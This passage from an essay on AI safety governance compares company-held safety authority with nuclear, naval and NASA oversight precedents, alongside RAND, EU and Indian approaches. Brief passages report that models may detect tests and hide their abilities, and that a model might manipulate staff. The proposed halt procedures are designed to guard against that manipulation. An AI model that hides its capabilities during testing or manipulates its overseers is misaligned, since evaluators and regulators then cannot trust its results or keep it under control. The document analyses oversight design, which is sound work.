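These accounts don't settle the dispute, and both sides may be partly right. A company with valuable secrets needs confidentiality rules, and someone can break a sensible one while sincerely trying to do safety work. But OpenAI wrote the policies, ran the investigation and chose the punishment. Even if it was right on every point, its remaining safety staff now have to guess how much they can tell an outside evaluator without being punished, just as the accord is about to bring in outside auditors.

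The California law bars companies from retaliating against safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to certain managers or public officials, but it does not protect outside evaluators. The accord's signatories could add protection by requiring the board's safety committee to approve any dismissal from the internal safety team. Many corporate boards already have a similar say over the head of internal audit.

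Anthropic used its authority differently the following month, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei, its chief executive, announced the delay on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that no incident had prompted it and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

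No regulator or auditor asked for this delay, so it is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept one for safety. It is weak evidence of how often that happens, because companies don't usually announce the delays they decided against. Amodei is also responsible for Anthropic's commercial success, and nothing in the accord would have prevented the company from starting on time.

The delay may have little effect on the wider race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's competitors did not stop and its own researchers can make progress in the meantime. But the estimate covers only timing, and the delay could be worth far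 more than two or three days if Anthropic uses it to prevent someone from stealing the model or to find a flaw in its training.

### Europe and India

The European Union has given public bodies more of this authority. Under its AI Act (2024), companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office can demand information and evaluate a model itself. From August 2026, the Commission can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU and its member countries also pay for "AI factories," where startups and researchers can use public supercomputers. A separate organization runs the supercomputers, so the AI Office isn't responsible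 for keeping them in use, but the Commission must still promote European AI as well as regulate it. In July 2026, European lawmakers postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

India has put its AI safety institute inside the program that promotes AI. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion, over five years. The mission subsidizes computing and supports companies that build Indian models. In January 2025 the government announced that the institute would sit under the mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" branch and work through a network of universities and other research institutions. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) gave the institute research, testing and advisory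 work, left enforcement to existing regulators and advised against a separate AI law for the time being. Under this arrangement, safety researchers can easily reach developers who are still designing their models. But the institute can't stop a release, and criticizing a model that the mission has paid for would embarrass the program that funds the institute.

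## How far the history applies to AI

The White House accord leaves most safety authority with the companies. Some authors propose giving the government more of it, borrowing from the Navy, nuclear power and other industries that handle dangerous technology. Some critics think AI is too unlike a reactor or a spacecraft for the history to help much. Others complain that AI developers invoke the nuclear age but ignore its safety rules.

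### One government project

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government should start such a project, but describes how to make one less dangerous.

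The main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or block each larger model. The technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low. They would do this before training a model, partway through training, before using it for their own research, and whenever they wanted to give it access to more systems. Each time, the project would wait until a supermajority of the board approved.

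Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by calling a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had become good at manipulating people. Whoever asked for the halt would have to give the project's auditors a written justification within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt. Under these rules, a junior engineer would have much more power than Rodney Rocha had at NASA, where managers turned down a request for pictures of Columbia's wing.

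The board would also be stronger than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of its models, whose recommendations the Energy Department can reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants legal protection for dissenters, who could stay anonymous and send a representative to argue for them. The proposal's weak point is that it mostly leaves open who would fund the project's auditors and decide their promotions. NASA's safety offices had trouble for decades over the same two issues.

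A single project would have some advantages over competing companies. It could apply one set of limits without the risk that the least careful company would win. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, for example, addressed that risk by allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was pulling ahead. The government may also be better than companies at protecting models from foreign spies.

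The Manhattan Project is a poor example of successful secrecy, though. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history. In one of them, Ord argues that Soviet spying defeated even the security at Los Alamos. Rivals would probably stay close behind an AI project too, so its leaders could not count on having time left for safety work at the end.

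A single project would also concentrate a great deal of power in a few people. It might hire most of the experts who could otherwise check its work, which seems especially serious because the board would need outside experts. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a careless government project could do more harm than leaving AI to the companies.

### A Rickover for naval AI

Two naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, made a narrower proposal in *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, a War on the Rocks article written when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was new. They wanted the chief of naval operations to make one person accountable for getting AI into the fleet. This leader would know both AI and military operations, and would control the program's structure, training and who could join. The new center might give the leader a second source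 of authority, as the Atomic Energy Commission had given Rickover.

McLemore and Jimenez thought that military personnel should oversee AI weapons, not the companies that build them. Operators would study enough theory to know when to distrust an algorithm. They would also need judgment about when to switch it off, since shutting down a system during a fight may not be the safest choice.

The proposal copies more of Rickover's power to get things done than of the checks that came with it. McLemore and Jimenez wanted someone willing to "aggressively push the interests of their program," which would describe George Mueller at Apollo equally well. They didn't propose a long fixed term, outside review of designs or inspectors who could stop work. Rickover also chose ordinary water as a coolant because industry already understood it, and AI developers have no design they understand nearly as well.

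### Rules borrowed from other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, looked at compliance rules in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards. It concerns security, meaning how AI developers protect their systems from theft, misuse and tampering. The schemes in the report would not establish whether a well-guarded model is safe.

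Under the strictest scheme, Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Developers that use the most computing power to train a model (above 10²⁶ operations, in the report's example) would face inspections and simulated attacks by government hackers. All developers covered by the regulator would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The regulator could fine a company or suspend its training and releases.

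A milder scheme would require developers to get authorization before selling to federal agencies. Each developer would choose its own assessor from an approved list. A company that lost its authorization would lose government customers but could still sell the same model to everyone else. Alternatively, an industry consortium could write standards, accredit auditors and publish the results. The report's last option is self-regulation with government help, such as intelligence about threats. The White House accord falls between the last two options, because the companies have promised outside audits but no consortium certifies them.

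| Proposal | Writes requirements | Can waive them | Verifies compliance | Can stop work | Controls safety staff's budgets and careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central AGI project | The board | Nobody, on paper | Internal auditors and a risk team | Technical staff briefly, then the board, or the president | Mostly undecided |
| Naval AI leader, if the Navy copied Rickover's role | The leader | The leader | The leader's staff | The leader | The leader |
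| RAND's federal regulator | The regulator | The regulator, by extending deadlines | Government inspectors and hackers | The regulator | Congress for the regulator, companies for their own staff |
| RAND's federal authorization | A federal office | The same office, by extending deadlines | An assessor the company chooses | The office, for government use only | Mostly the company |
| RAND's industry consortium | Its members | Its committees | Accredited auditors | Nobody | The companies |

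Mitch and colleagues found good reasons to distrust self-certification. For years, US health officials relied mainly on medical organizations to assess their own data security. When officials began auditing a sample of these organizations, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found weak protections. Many contractors now need an outside assessment.

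The RAND team expected a federal regulator to achieve the most security and impose the highest costs. A consortium would probably set weaker standards but know more about the technology. The team could not say which existing schemes work best, because companies publish little about their own security.

### Limits that engineers can measure

Reactor and spacecraft engineers could state many hazards as numbers. In a hypothetical example, a shield must keep the radiation in a corridor to 0.01 millisieverts an hour (a millisievert is a unit of radiation dose). The rate would be 10 millisieverts an hour without a shield, and every 10 centimeters of the material cuts it to a tenth, so the shield must be 30 centimeters thick. If the contractor delivers one that is 29 centimeters thick, the rate is 10 × 10^(−2.9), or about 0.0126 millisieverts an hour, which is 26% over the limit.

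The technical authority knows how much a waiver would raise the radiation dose. Someone who spends 100 hours a year in the corridor would receive 1.26 millisieverts instead of 1. Limiting that person to 79 hours would bring the dose back to 1. Any trained inspector with a meter could check the result, and the shield blocks the same amount of radiation whether or not an inspector is present.

Suppose an AI model must not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Testers send it 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. For requests like those, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But someone who wants a weapon will keep trying other requests. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

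Counting refusals also doesn't show how much an answer would help, since some of the information is already in textbooks. To measure that, testers would have to compare novices working with and without the model, on tasks harmless enough to be legal but similar enough to dangerous ones to be informative.

| Question | Reactor shielding | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| How would someone measure it? | Radiation in the corridor | Refusals, expert judgment and trials with novices |
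| What would a waiver mean? | A known extra dose, which shorter shifts can offset | An uncertain extra chance of catastrophe, which limits on access might reduce |
| Who could verify it? | A trained inspector with a meter | Specialists in AI and biology with access to the model |

Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025 that many existing tests checked for abilities well below the level that would cause a catastrophe. Models could sometimes detect when they were being tested, and might hide their abilities. Developers could build more demanding tests, such as testing whether a model can guide an amateur through the whole process of making a weapon, but these would be expensive. In December 2026, the companies in the White House accord were still writing their own minimum standards, so there were still no agreed limits.

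The contrast with nuclear power is weaker for the overall risk of a disaster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects designers to show that each reactor would have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. 100 such reactors could therefore have up to one meltdown a century on average. This rate is too low to measure by running a reactor, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts.

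They also learned to do this late. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, trace the method to a government study published in 1975, 20 years after Nautilus first went to sea. The study had large gaps, including earthquakes and aging equipment, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island that same year was of a type the study had rated among the most likely.

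Rickover's engineers started with precise limits for pipes and shielding but no reliable figure for the chance of a meltdown. AI developers could set similar limits now on which systems a model can reach, or how quickly staff must be able to shut it down. But they lack a good account of how those limits combine. An engineer can calculate how much water a burst pipe will let into a submarine, but nobody can yet calculate what would follow if a model got past one of its safeguards.

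### A case for stricter nuclear standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that because there are no agreed limits, AI companies and safety organizations have set their own, and have borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case" without the rigor engineers expect. They want AI in weapons and critical infrastructure to meet the standards that already apply to other equipment there.

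One model for AI is the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in daily life. He thought that technical experts in a democracy should calculate risks and let others decide which to accept. On this view, neither a company's engineers nor a board of AI specialists should decide how much risk the public takes.

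The argument is strongest when a model has a defined use. If a model helps to fly an aircraft, regulators can ask how often it may fail and refuse to approve it until the developer has good evidence. The argument is harder to apply to a general-purpose model before anyone knows what people will do with it. Khlaaf and Myers West regard the lack of a defined use as part of the problem, and they are right that a developer who can't describe the intended use can't show that the model is safe for it.

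Governments can also loosen numerical limits under pressure, and it is harder to agree on an acceptable radiation dose than to measure one. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that governments are now using the AI race to weaken nuclear safety, because AI companies want more electricity for their data centers. In May 2025 President Trump told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk. Critics can point to weak evidence of harm at low doses, but the main international scientific bodies still support the assumption.

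### Expertise inside the companies

Naval Reactors had about 300 engineers at headquarters and thousands more staff at two government-owned laboratories. The US government has nothing similar for AI, and the best models belong to private companies. RAND's team worried that officials might not know enough to write good requirements or keep them up to date.

However, Apollo also relied on private expertise. North American Aviation built the command module and knew it better than anyone at NASA did, but NASA employed enough engineers to question the company's work. AI is easier to oversee than some other industries because only a handful of companies have the most advanced models, and a few hundred specialists could monitor them closely. US health data rules, by contrast, apply to more than a million organizations, and the office that enforces them once had only 60 investigators.

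Hiring the right few hundred people would be difficult because companies pay well and publishing research on machine learning doesn't make someone an expert on its dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey in which most of the 111 AI experts had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Some of the necessary people work at independent evaluators such as METR or at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An expert government office would also need access to unreleased models, which companies now grant voluntarily.

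### Copies and new uses

NASA decided whether to launch each flight. AI developers have no single decision like that, because users can connect a released model to new tools or adapt it for work that nobody tested. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, whereas AI models spread cheaply once their weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, become public.

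Making several smaller decisions is part of the answer. The central project's board would review a model again whenever it gained new permissions, much as a submarine loses its SUBSAFE certification when someone opens a critical system. Reviews should also start well before release, because someone could steal or misuse a model while its developer was still testing it. The Apollo 1 crew also died before launch, during a ground test that nobody had classed as hazardous.

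A mistaken safety waiver can be corrected only while someone controls the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it or restrict what users can do. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall every copy, so the mistake would be permanent. That is a good reason to require stronger evidence before releasing weights than before offering the same model through a website.

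In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues respond to critics of the nuclear comparison by saying that the relevant precedent is civilian reactors, not bombs. This answers the objection that governments controlled nuclear weapons centrally, but reactors, like bombs, still differ from AI models in that a thief can't copy them.

Nuclear liability law is a more useful precedent. A nuclear operator can be liable for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would make a company bear more of the loss if someone stole a poorly guarded model, which would give it more reason to wait until its security was ready. However, US law caps nuclear liability, so the public still bears much of the cost of the worst accidents.

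### Rivals who may not wait

A safety authority can halt one country's program without slowing anyone else's. In the earlier example of a missed inspection, someone who considered all the harms should wait at any risk above 0.6%. If a rival's progress made the delay ten times as harmful, that threshold would rise to 6%. Even someone with good incentives might then accept a lot of danger because they misjudged the rival.

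According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. Its leaders had accepted a small risk that the first bomb test would set fire to the atmosphere. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that a separate body track China's progress, so that the people building AGI cannot exaggerate it to justify going faster. Independent tracking is as important as an independent check on the risk of an accident, since either estimate can change the decision.

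Apollo shows that a program can stop for safety during a race and still win. NASA spent about 18 months recovering from the 1967 fire even though it believed the Soviet Union might reach the Moon first. But losing that race would mainly have hurt American prestige. An AI lead could matter more if the leader used its models to build better ones and pulled further ahead.

An agreement between rivals would reduce the pressure. The Cold War offers some encouragement, since in 1988 American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to detect underground nuclear explosions. AI would be harder to monitor. Inspectors can measure how enriched a country's uranium is, but a visit to a data center would not reveal whether its computers had been training a forbidden model. Baker, whose work is covered in Hatz's review, thinks monitoring may be manageable if inspectors concentrate on specialized chips.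 Others in the review note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that controlling them does little about models that already exist.

### A few famous cases

The best-known programs are a poor sample. Historians write about Apollo because it reached the Moon, and about Challenger and Thresher because people died. A program with bad safety arrangements and good luck would attract much less attention. Also, nobody can rerun the Navy's nuclear program without Rickover to see what difference he made.

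Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts, widen the range of policies people take seriously, and show which are unlikely to transfer. This is a fair defense of studying the history, but it doesn't help much with predicting how well a particular arrangement would work for AI.

RAND's team chose its cases partly for their variety, from medical records and credit cards to nuclear plants. In Gujarat, researchers randomly assigned factories to different auditing systems, an experiment that historians can't run on Apollo. Both sources support the fairly narrow claim that companies and the auditors they choose tend to report better compliance than an independent check finds. They don't show that independent checks would catch a dangerous AI model, which also depends on whether the auditors have a test that works.
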